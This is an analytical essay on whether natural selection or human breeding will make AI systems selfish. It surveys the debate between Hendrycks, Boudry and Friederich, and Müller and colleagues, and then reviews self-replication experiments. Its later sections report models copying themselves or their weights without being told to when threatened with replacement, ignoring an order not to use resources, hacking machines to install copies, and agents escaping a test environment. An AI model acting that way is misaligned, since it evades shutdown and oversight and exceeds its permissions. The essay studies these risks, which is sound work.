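Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. A population of AIs that doubled every month would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, so this could happen quickly if the AIs could get enough computers. But causing a disastrous shortage of electricity wouldn't put the AIs in charge of humanity's decisions.

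Hendrycks connects spreading to power more strongly, because in his account AIs spread into jobs, and jobs carry authority. A dozen AIs that run power grids may matter more than a million in toys. If the AIs that win these jobs are also the hardest to remove, their share of important decisions could grow much as the rare variant's share of the population does, even if none of them wants to dominate. But this depends on people continuing to hand over authority and being unable to take it back later.

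Selfish AIs would also compete with one another. Hendrycks worries about a world of AIs in perpetual conflict, in which people might be able to play one AI off against another.

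## The case that machines are bred and do not evolve as animals do

Hendrycks and Szathmáry's team expect natural selection to make AIs selfish because it made so many animals and microbes selfish. Their critics reply that machines have a different kind of history. People often merge four separate objections here:

- Machines cannot threaten humanity unless they can reproduce.
- The urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through.
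- Training selects an AI's parameters, not whole systems that have to survive.
- People decide which AIs get copied, so AIs are more like domestic animals than wild ones.

Only the objection about reproduction gives a reason to think that an AI that already wanted control would fail to get it. The others concern whether an AI would come to want control. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow separates these questions in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but he questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Someone who shares his doubts can still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about who would win.

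### Machines that cannot reproduce

The geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, recalls a meeting at which the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer thinks this can't happen unless computers learn to copy themselves without human help and keep getting better at it. Without self-reproduction, he writes, they can never be an existential threat, except by accidentally starting a nuclear explosion that kills everyone. Lederberg thought biological warfare far more dangerous than chemical warfare, and Bodmer's explanation is that biological weapons can reproduce. He argues that a computer that improved itself might cause problems, but there would still be only one of it.

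Bodmer's exception is hard to confine to nuclear accidents. If a machine without offspring could kill everyone by mistake, it could presumably do so on purpose. Bodmer also fears that someone will engineer a virus that is deadly and easily spread. If an AI designed one, the AI would not need to reproduce, because the virus would.

Reproduction matters more for keeping control than for gaining it. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI's working chips fail each year. Without replacements, half would be gone in under seven years, and only about 12 per cent would still work after twenty. This would be a serious obstacle, because a takeover has to be irreversible.

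But the AI could rely on people to make the replacements, as a virus relies on the machinery of a living cell to reproduce. An AI that controlled people could have them build its chips, and companies already copy AIs because customers pay for them. Bodmer's objection therefore rules out lasting success only for an AI that can neither replace its own hardware nor get people to do it.

### A drive that machines did not inherit

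In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI did not evolve, and so has neither a survival instinct nor the urge to dominate that comes with one. In their view, intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. According to a summary by Turing Post, they add that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

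The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. In a passage from his book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he calls the takeover scenario the "Robopocalypse" and finds it more dubious than climate change or nuclear war. He thinks people confuse intelligence with the motive to dominate because evolution happened to give humans both.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains in more detail where such motives come from. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given animals internal warnings that make them reject a bad option before it kills them. For instance, an animal spits out a bitter berry because it might be poisonous. Because animals also compete for food and other resources, many evolved a drive to get them first and keep rivals away.

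A language model has no body to maintain in this way. Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, the model would just stop and do nothing to restore the supply. People have also selected AI for usefulness, which he thinks makes it submissive, sometimes dangerously so. Chatbots have agreed with disturbed users until some of those users became psychotic or killed themselves.

This is a good reason not to assume that an AI shares the ambitions of a chimpanzee or a Roman emperor. But ambition could have other sources, including instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power for the sake of some unrelated task. Heylighen rejects that possibility because he thinks no machine could do the necessary calculations. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player who wanted to examine every game would have to consider

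30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An AI therefore can't search all possible plans for the one that makes the most paperclips. It needs a sense of what is relevant, and language models get theirs from human writing, which also carries human values. Heylighen concludes that great intelligence can't be combined with just any goal.

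Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because Stockfish can't examine all those games either and still beats every human player. The calculation rules out perfect planning, but a machine could pursue a narrow goal very well without planning perfectly. Human writing is also an uncertain safeguard, because people have written a great deal about the wars, coups and conspiracies that Heylighen himself says fill history.

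Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, blames some of the confusion on the word "goal". An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist in every situation and belong to a self it tries to preserve, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

One of Boudry's readers replied that AIs are no longer just chatbots, and that agents now pursue goals for longer and longer periods. Another pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident doesn't show that the agents had an animal's drives, so it doesn't refute Boudry's distinction. But people constantly give AIs tasks, and in this case a task was enough to lead agents to break into another company's computers.

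Even if designed machines never acquired a desire to rule on their own, a person could give them one. Heylighen accepts that terrorists and criminals will give AIs harmful goals, and he relies on training the AIs to refuse them.

### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, accepts that selection shapes AI, but argues that it selects different things. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. One that dies before it reproduces passes on nothing, so every surviving lineage has had to be good at staying alive. Training instead adjusts an AI's parameters, which include its weights, to reduce the "loss", a number that measures how badly it does on its training tasks. In the simplest method, each weight *w* changes by the rule

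new *w* = *w* − η × d*L*/d*w*

where *L* is the loss, d*L*/d*w* is how steeply the loss rises as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and its loss is *L* = (*w* − 3)². With a learning rate η of 0.1, the slope is −4, so gradient descent moves *w* to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The next step moves *w* to 1.72 and cuts the loss to about 1.64. Nothing dies or reproduces in this process, and each version helps to determine the next, whereas an animal that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to its successors. The loss also contains no term for the system's own survival.

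Drexler finds the same pattern at other levels. Developers choose designs, data and training methods because they produce useful systems. One team can adopt another's invention at once, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds. A single product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, so it can be hard to say which entity would be trying to survive. In an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that even superintelligent AI could take the form of many services, with agents as only one kind of product. But he also warned that these services could help people build dangerous agents.

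Training can reward survival indirectly, however. A program that learns to play Pac-Man earns more points if it avoids the ghosts, so it learns to stay alive within the game. As Drexler says of games in general, this doesn't teach it to want to play. But an agent trained on office tasks that last for months might learn to avoid interruptions, which could include a real shutdown.

Drexler accepts that particular conditions or design choices can make an AI goal-directed or self-preserving, and he calls this "contingent agency". An AI might learn such behaviour through rewards, or by imitating people in its training text who want to go on living and gain power. He expects developers to find this easier to correct than a basic drive, through training, design and governance. He may be right, but developers would have to notice the behaviour before they could correct it.

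His point about parameters also doesn't answer Hendrycks, who is writing about what happens after training, when companies and customers decide which whole systems to keep. Drexler compares these systems to domestic animals, which people have selected to be useful and pleasing. Boudry and Friederich develop this comparison much further.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but think the conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble a textbook case of evolution. Slime moulds are further from the textbook case than most animals because they have no clear divide between generations. Empires are even further from it because they can grow at one another's expense without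 clearly reproducing.

One dimension of the space is how accurately parents are copied. Natural selection needs accurate copies, or useful traits would disappear, but it also needs a few mistakes, or nothing new would arise. When cells copy DNA, they initially get about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair generally reduce the rate to no more than one in ten billion in organisms such as animals and plants. In a genome of three billion letters, that is at most about one error in every three copies. Computers can copy weights exactly, so new variants of an AI may come mainly from changes that designers make on purpose. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear what the main source of variation would be.

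In textbook evolution, most genetic changes are small, and a population moves gradually towards whatever works better. Engineers, however, can replace a whole AI design at once because they partly understand how it works. This would make it harder for selfishness to build up in small steps, though developers who reuse old data and models may carry some traits into the new design.

Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents, but AI companies borrow from competitors and release models for anyone to use. Suppose each new AI takes half of its traits from its own predecessor and half from an industry average. The differences between lineages would halve in every generation, and only about 3 per cent would remain after five. Selection between lineages would then have little variation to act on. However, sharing can also spread a harmful trait faster than reproduction would, as happens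 when bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance.

Boudry and Friederich rely most on the argument that foresighted designers direct how machines evolve. People can direct evolution both by choosing which variants to make and by choosing which ones to keep. Choosing which to keep has more effect, because whoever picks among the variants decides what they lead to, even if they arise at random. Aircraft designers, for example, have learned partly by trial and error, but they also use the laws of aerodynamics and try to build planes that fly well.

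These differences weaken any prediction of selfish AIs that is based on the selfishness of animals. But the framework has no threshold for how Darwinian a population must be before selfishness becomes likely, so we can't use it to rule selfishness out.

### Dogs, spaniels and soldiers

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with deliberate selection by breeders before turning to natural selection, which isn't deliberate. He wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both processes meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks's prediction depends on the distinction, because he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding and then predicts the traits that selection without a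 breeder tends to produce.

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection because they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient, and often kill aggressive dogs or stop them breeding. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and describing the spaniel's genes as cunningly manipulating people adds nothing to this explanation. The genes would be selfish in the evolutionary sense, but that doesn't make the spaniel selfish.

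Boudry and Friederich think that AIs are domesticated in the sense that people control which ones get developed, approved and released. They don't mean that the AIs are safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs for lethality. Under complete human control, selection would produce whatever the people in charge wanted, including an AI that was very good at seizing power for them.

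Boudry and Friederich define domestication as control over reproduction. This definition is common in biology, but in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species have arisen from a wider range of relationships with people. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most house cats choose their own mates. They can define the word this way, but then they can't count the tameness of every domestic species as evidence that human control works.

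A clever AI might work out what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness until it was free. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to produce this deception, each generation would need to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but selfishness could first appear by accident in training, or an AI could deceive people to pursue some other goal. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AIs could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't involve natural selection, but they leave those out of their argument.

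### Whether competition ruins the breeding

Hendrycks expects commercial competition to override what people want from AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition, together with regulation, has made dangerous technologies safer in some industries. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, although some early critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

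Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from technologies such as nuclear reactors and aeroplanes in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't concentrate on a few known faults, as they can with a loss of coolant in a reactor. And engineers don't understand the inside of an AI as they understand an aeroplane. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. The results were sometimes bad, as when domesticated potatoes turned poisonous, but this didn't make the selection blind. They also expect AI's many uses to bring many kinds of testing, and see no reason why this should favour a drive to dominate.

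Plane crashes are easy to see, and the aviation industry survives each one and can learn from it. AI may lack this advantage. If an AI behaved well until it could take over, rival developers would have no earlier failure to advertise, and its makers would have no chance to improve the next model. The examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about a failure that nobody could recover from.

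### When the breeder loses control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs escaped. Animals that regain control over their own reproduction "go feral". AIs that copied themselves with variations and without human supervision could likewise start to evolve by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs competing for computing time and money over many generations would fight for survival and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

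Boudry and Friederich borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. An army that wants the ultimate soldier builds a robot factory and surrounds it with a jungle and a high wall. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use its printers to make more of their kind. The robots become smarter and deadlier with each generation. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone would set up such a contest on purpose, or that an accident would have much the same effect.

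Escaped AIs might not evolve blindly, however. If they were intelligent, they could choose which features to keep in their successors, perhaps with more foresight than people have ever had about their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich see this as a reason to doubt that natural selection will dominate the future. But it is a weak reason to expect AIs to be harmless, because a machine that wanted power could design its successors to be good at getting it.

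A reader of Boudry's essay adds that escaped animals keep traces of their breeding. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely than wolves to be friendly to people. AIs selected for obedience might likewise stay fairly obedient for a while. But if disobedient copies spread faster, how long the obedience lasted would depend on how quickly the AIs reproduced.

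### The exchange of 2026

Boudry used this argument against the warning about evolvable AI that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He made it in a letter to the journal and in a longer essay. They replied in July 2026, and he answered their reply. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether breeding by humans offers much protection until then.

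Müller and colleagues warn that selecting AIs for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, could erode human control. Boudry answers that people have been making chess programs stronger for decades, and that these programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

However, a chess program is strong only at chess, which gives it no way to manipulate its owner. General intelligence includes skills, such as persuasion and programming, that would help an AI escape if it tried.

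Cattle breeding partly supports both positions. According to *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle*, domestic cattle have brains 25.6 per cent smaller than those of wild oxen, and the reduction is twice as large in docile dairy breeds as in aggressive fighting breeds. Breeders therefore changed temperament as well as milk yield, which suggests that developers could select AIs for obedience too. But docility in cattle went with smaller brains, while developers want AIs to be both obedient and more intelligent. Cattle are no precedent for that combination, though they don't show that it is impossible, because brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

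The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes an AI's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify it. They think this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Even if the developer selects for docility, others may select for skill at holding people's attention, evading filters or attacking computers.

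Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes led to very different dogs. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. If some people breed addictive or malicious AIs, he blames those people rather than blind evolution, much as he blames tobacco companies for the design of cigarettes.

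He is right about the cause, but more breeders also mean more chances for one of them to lose control. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing an AI that could spread on its own, the chance of at least one release within a year would be about 63 per cent. Different tastes also protect people only where they differ, and owners who want their AIs for very different jobs might all prefer one that works without supervision.

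Boudry concedes to Müller and colleagues that judging complex AIs only by their outward behaviour is somewhat risky, but he notes that breeders judged animals the same way until they could alter genes directly. So people can breed useful animals without understanding their biology. But an AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently until the test is over, which a dog can't do.

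In their reply, Müller and colleagues also argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or from training, gives an AI leverage over people. Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false markings on its wings doesn't know it is fooling predators, but the genes for the markings spread because predators are fooled. A language model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools someone, so he thinks it produces only the appearance of deception, much as it might declare undying love in a romance. In his earlier essay, he also argued that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception makes a model less likely to spread.

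This is a reasonable account of where the behaviour comes from. It is less reassuring to people the AI has misled, who hold a false belief either way. Retraining also works only against deception that companies catch.

The most heated disagreement is over an analogy with the COVID-19 pandemic. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions", after the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AIs have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accepted his point about the virus but replied that he had misunderstood them. They said they meant that people had known all the conceivable routes to such a disease beforehand and could have limited them with stricter regulation.

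Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He also thinks it would be very hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. He seems right about the history of the virus, although an AI can learn to break into computers during training, so it wouldn't need millions of years in the wild. But his doubts about prediction hardly support his more relaxed view of the danger. If nobody can foresee how AIs might escape, people have more reason to limit the conditions that would let them spread.

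Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle ignores what people lose when they reject a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution in places that avoided nuclear power, and for cases of blindness that Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop rich in vitamin A, could have prevented. But he takes the risk of an irreversible catastrophe more seriously, and supports a ban on releasing AIs that copy themselves.

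Boudry thinks accidents or malicious people will probably release some feral AIs eventually, and that these would be very hard to eliminate. But he expects a long arms race with no final victory, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. This is better evidence against extinction than against takeover, since a parasite can control its host without wiping out the host species, as the lancet fluke does with ants.

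Boudry himself mentions an important exception. Early humans, a uniquely intelligent species, drove several species of very large and much less intelligent animals to extinction. He replies that feral AIs would also have to compete with tame AIs, which people could send to hunt them down. Mammoths had no such allies, but tame AIs would help people only if they stayed loyal and could match the feral ones.

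## Whether machine reproduction differs in ways that protect us

Boudry's confidence depends on people keeping control of how AIs reproduce. Machine reproduction also differs from animal reproduction in that a computer can copy a model exactly, an AI can pass on what it has learned, and developers borrow from one another and redesign their systems on purpose. Any of these differences could slow the spread of power-seeking, speed it up or redirect selection towards something else.

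The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses, helps separate these effects. Its first term, Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, is the effect of selection, and its second, E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*, is the effect of changes made during copying. If *z* is now 1 for a variant that seeks power and 0 for one that doesn't, its average is the share of variants that seek power.

Suppose 10 of 100 variants seek power and leave 1.2 copies each on average, while the other 90 leave 1.0. Then 12 of the 102 members of the next generation seek power, so selection raises the share from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent. If developers remove the trait from 15 per cent of the copies that inherit it, 10.2 of the 102 still seek power, and the share stays at 10 per cent. The first term of the equation is about +0.018 and the second about −0.018.

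If developers can't see the trait, they can't remove it, so the second term is zero and power-seekers make up half the population after about 12 generations.

The problem is harder to notice when only some variants hide the trait. Suppose one of the ten power-seekers hides it, as do all its descendants, while developers keep correcting 15 per cent of the visible power-seekers' copies. After 14 generations, the visible power-seekers have fallen from 9 to about 8 per cent of the population, so the correction appears to be working. But the hidden ones now outnumber them, and the true share of power-seekers has risen to nearly 18 per cent.

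These numbers are invented, and the equation can't supply real ones. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it describes a change but doesn't predict it.

### Copies without errors

*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that the second term of the equation is zero when copying is free of errors. Exact copying therefore does not weaken selection among existing variants. A power-seeking variant gets the full benefit of its advantage because none of its copies lose the trait by accident. Frequent errors could hold it back, because *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

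But exact copying also produces no new variants. If all 100 variants were identical, the first term would be zero as well, and the population could grow without evolving. A million exact copies of a well-behaved model will also be well behaved. So exact copying slows the appearance of dangerous traits, but any that have already appeared spread faster.

However, a system that copies itself may not keep doing so accurately. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, ran a population of 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had to recognise handwritten digits and copy a 100-bit string that encoded its own design. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and copying errors became the offspring's mutations. An inherited setting divided each network's training between the two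 tasks, so selection could affect how accurately networks copied themselves. The mutation rate evolved during the run, and the networks also adapted to their task.

The researchers still controlled much of the process. They chose the digit task, fixed the population size and used a separate, non-evolving network to turn each string of bits into a working program. Offspring inherited a design but none of their parent's learned weights, so each had to train from scratch.

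Today's language models differ on both points. Ordinary software copies their weights, regardless of the models' own skill at copying, and the copies keep everything learned in training. An agent built on a model also has instructions, memories and tools, which it may be able to rewrite. Two agents with identical weights can therefore come to behave differently and pass those differences on to their copies.

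### Inheriting what a parent learned

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls it "Lamarckian evolution" when later models or agents inherit learned improvements. The term comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals could inherit what their parents had acquired in life, though a blacksmith's children aren't born with a blacksmith's strong arms. The paper distinguishes this from Darwinian selection among existing variants and from "agent-directed evolution", in which the AI itself decides how much effort to put into searching for better versions.

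Inherited learning speeds up evolution. In the example, suppose 2 per cent of the copies of harmless variants learn while working that collecting extra permissions is useful, and their successors inherit the habit. That adds 1.8 power-seekers to the 12, so the share rises to 13.5 per cent instead of 11.8, doubling the increase. Learning could also produce the first power-seeker in a population that had none, which selection can't do.

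Developers can use the same route to pass on good habits. Whether the habits passed on are good or bad depends on what an AI's training and work reward, so this difference protects people only if those rewards are right.

As Boudry and Friederich argue, borrowing between lineages makes rival systems more alike, so selection between them has less variation to act on. But it also lets a single part spread without the rest of the system. Rana and Singh support a proposal by Müller and colleagues to treat adapters (small sets of weights that developers add to a model), fine-tuned versions and merged models as genetic material. A popular adapter could be used in a hundred products after the model it was made for had disappeared. Borrowing therefore slows selection among whole AIs and shifts it towards their parts. A safety fix can spread the same way, provided other developers want it.

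### Redesign

Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, then building and testing, rather than by breeding them from a population of flapping machines. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that engineers will create artificial general intelligence in much the same way. In its preferred analogy, the programmers' code corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to an animal's learning during its lifetime. The paper calls this "intelligent design, not evolution" because engineers have taken over evolution's role.

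This is right about learning algorithms, which people mostly write and understand. But the essay accepts that automated search produces the trained model. Engineers understand that model much less well, and a tendency to seek power would most likely be in it.

Redesign can also change a population without any selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the hypothetical example of songs that become simpler with each generation of singers. This might happen because each singer simplifies the songs while learning them, even if simple songs have no advantage over complicated ones. Likewise, if AIs became steadily more inclined to seek power, the cause might be a series of choices by developers who wanted more independent products. Redesign steers evolution towards the AIs that developers build, which aren't always the ones they intended to build.

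*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) tried to measure how far AI development differs from biological evolution. Spiro collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers had removed or changed part of an AI's architecture and measured the effect on performance. Removing a whole component made the system worse in 68 per cent of 568 cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. The overall shape of the distribution was similar to that for mutations in the organisms Spiro compares, but only 1 to 6 per cent of those mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the extra improvements in AI to engineers searching deliberately, whereas mutation is blind.

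The evidence for the 13 per cent figure is weak. In Spiro's dataset, none of the changes in the 140 manually collected experiments was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent in the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. Removing a part from a finished design also tests whether that part was useful, not how often engineers' new ideas work. And Spiro had to reconstruct the biological distributions from published summaries.

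The study's other finding may matter more for the argument about breeding. Spiro lists 14 architectural features, each invented independently three to five times by separate research groups. This suggests that developers facing similar problems often arrive at similar designs, whereas Boudry expects many breeders with different tastes to produce many different AIs. However, all 14 are technical features that improve performance, and none resembles a drive for power.

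### Who decides what gets copied

The domestication argument rests on human gatekeeping, which works through the first term of the Price equation. Gatekeepers decide how many copies each variant leaves, and so redirect selection towards whatever they want.

Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, shows what can happen without such a preference. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was to copy quickly. This produced parasites and made the programs shorter and shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy. But evolution in software isn't automatic, because random changes to ordinary code usually break it. An earlier system by Steen Rasmussen produced so many unstable programs that nobody could do proper experiments with it. Ray's improvements included stopping programs from writing over one another's memory.

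Tierra's successor, Avida, gives people back some control. Its programs also copy themselves, but they get more processing time if they solve logic problems that the experimenters have chosen. Even so, the physicist Chris Adami, who developed Avida, recalls in *Digital Evolution* that his team would leave an early version running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning, because a bug in their code had steered evolution. The biologist Rainey (2023) takes the surprising results of such experiments as a warning that self-copying AIs could evolve in directions that are hard to predict or control.

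These programs were far simpler than a language model, and none could leave its experiment. But Avida's bugs illustrate how gatekeeping fails. Selection follows the rule people actually apply, including its mistakes. Gatekeeping could protect people more than any of the other differences, but only while an AI needs their consent to be copied.

### Copying on request

Several groups have tested whether AIs still need people's help to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench, which covers skills such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at getting money and computers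 than at the later stages of installing themselves on those computers and staying there.

Because RepliBench scores each task separately, a high average doesn't mean that a model could complete them all in sequence. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also simplified the tasks, and thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

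In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told each of 32 AI systems to set up a working copy of itself on a second machine and gave it the credentials to use that machine. Each system had ten trials, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven trials. One model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. More capable models generally did better.

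*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that removed one form of help Pan and colleagues had given. Palisade told AI agents to break into a second machine before copying a model onto it. The table gives the results for the first machine in the test.

| Model | Attempts (excluding refusals) | Working copies | Success rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
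|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6 to 81 per cent between versions released nine months apart, and stronger models have appeared since. But the Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. A copy made by Opus 4.6 would therefore have had Qwen's abilities rather than those of Opus 4.6.

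The Qwen models copied themselves, and some copies made further copies. In one run, a single instruction started a chain of copies across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain reached the last machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

The targets were easy, since each had one deliberate weakness and no other defences, and the agents were following instructions. Refusals also mattered, since GPT-5.4 declined more than half of its 82 runs. But they are weak protection when a model's weights are public, because people can cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse, according to AISI.

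### Copying that nobody asked for

An AI that copies itself when told to is a tool that someone could misuse. For AIs to escape human control by themselves, at least one would have to copy itself without being told.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for self-replication. In one test, an agent had to keep an online service fast while demand rose. Nobody told it to make copies, but it could solve the problem by starting more copies of its own service. The test was whether it would stop when it had enough. Over ten trials, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in total and never exceeded what the task needed, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded it every time. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies.

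When the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. But Claude Sonnet 4, which had earlier been so restrained in how much it copied itself, still did so in all ten, and a version of Qwen3-32B did so in nine. So an agent can limit how much it copies itself and still ignore an order not to.

"Self-replication" is a strong name for this behaviour. The agents used a standard command to request more instances of a service they had permission to manage on a test cluster, as ordinary cloud software does automatically. They didn't copy their weights to someone else's machine. The experiment is better evidence of careless overuse than of attempted escape.

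Pan and colleagues describe something closer to an escape. They gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B a notice that its system was about to be replaced, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server without being told to, though copying was an obvious way to follow the instructions. The notice also gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, which may have suggested the idea.

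Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Meinke and others, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. So AIs have copied themselves, or tried to, without a direct order, in tests that gave them a reason. This behavior fits the argument from instrumental convergence, and natural selection isn't needed to explain it.

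### From copying to evolution

Replying to Boudry in July 2026, Müller and colleagues cited the experiments by Pan's and Air's teams as evidence that the threat is close. They described the first as replication "without explicit prompting" and the second as "unauthorized self-copying". Both descriptions omit the fact that most of Pan's trials and all of Air's began with an instruction to copy. But they acknowledged that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

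Palisade's chain could not have been evolving, because its copies had the same weights and instructions. With no inherited differences between them, both terms of the Price equation are zero. For the chain to evolve, copies would have to change in ways that they passed on and that affected how well they spread. This might happen if an agent kept notes on which approaches had worked and gave them to its copies.

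To sustain a population, each copy would also have to make at least one more, on average, before someone shuts it down. With a success rate of one in three, a copy needs an average of three attempts to replace itself. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 6 per cent by the third machine in one version of the test, and at that rate a copy needs about 17 attempts. Better defences would lower the success rate, and faster detection would reduce the number of attempts. The population could not sustain itself if these measures kept the average below one new copy per existing copy, even if some copies still reproduced.

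No AI in these experiments met Bodmer's condition of copying itself without human help and getting steadily better at it. Tierra's programs evolved for many generations, but inside an experiment that Ray could switch off. Language models have copied themselves from machine to machine, but only for a few steps.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious even about copying. In their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rated the evidence from 19 studies on eight dangerous properties and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their weakest rating. They had only two studies of replication, with conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the sharp improvement that Palisade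 measured.

### The record of computer viruses

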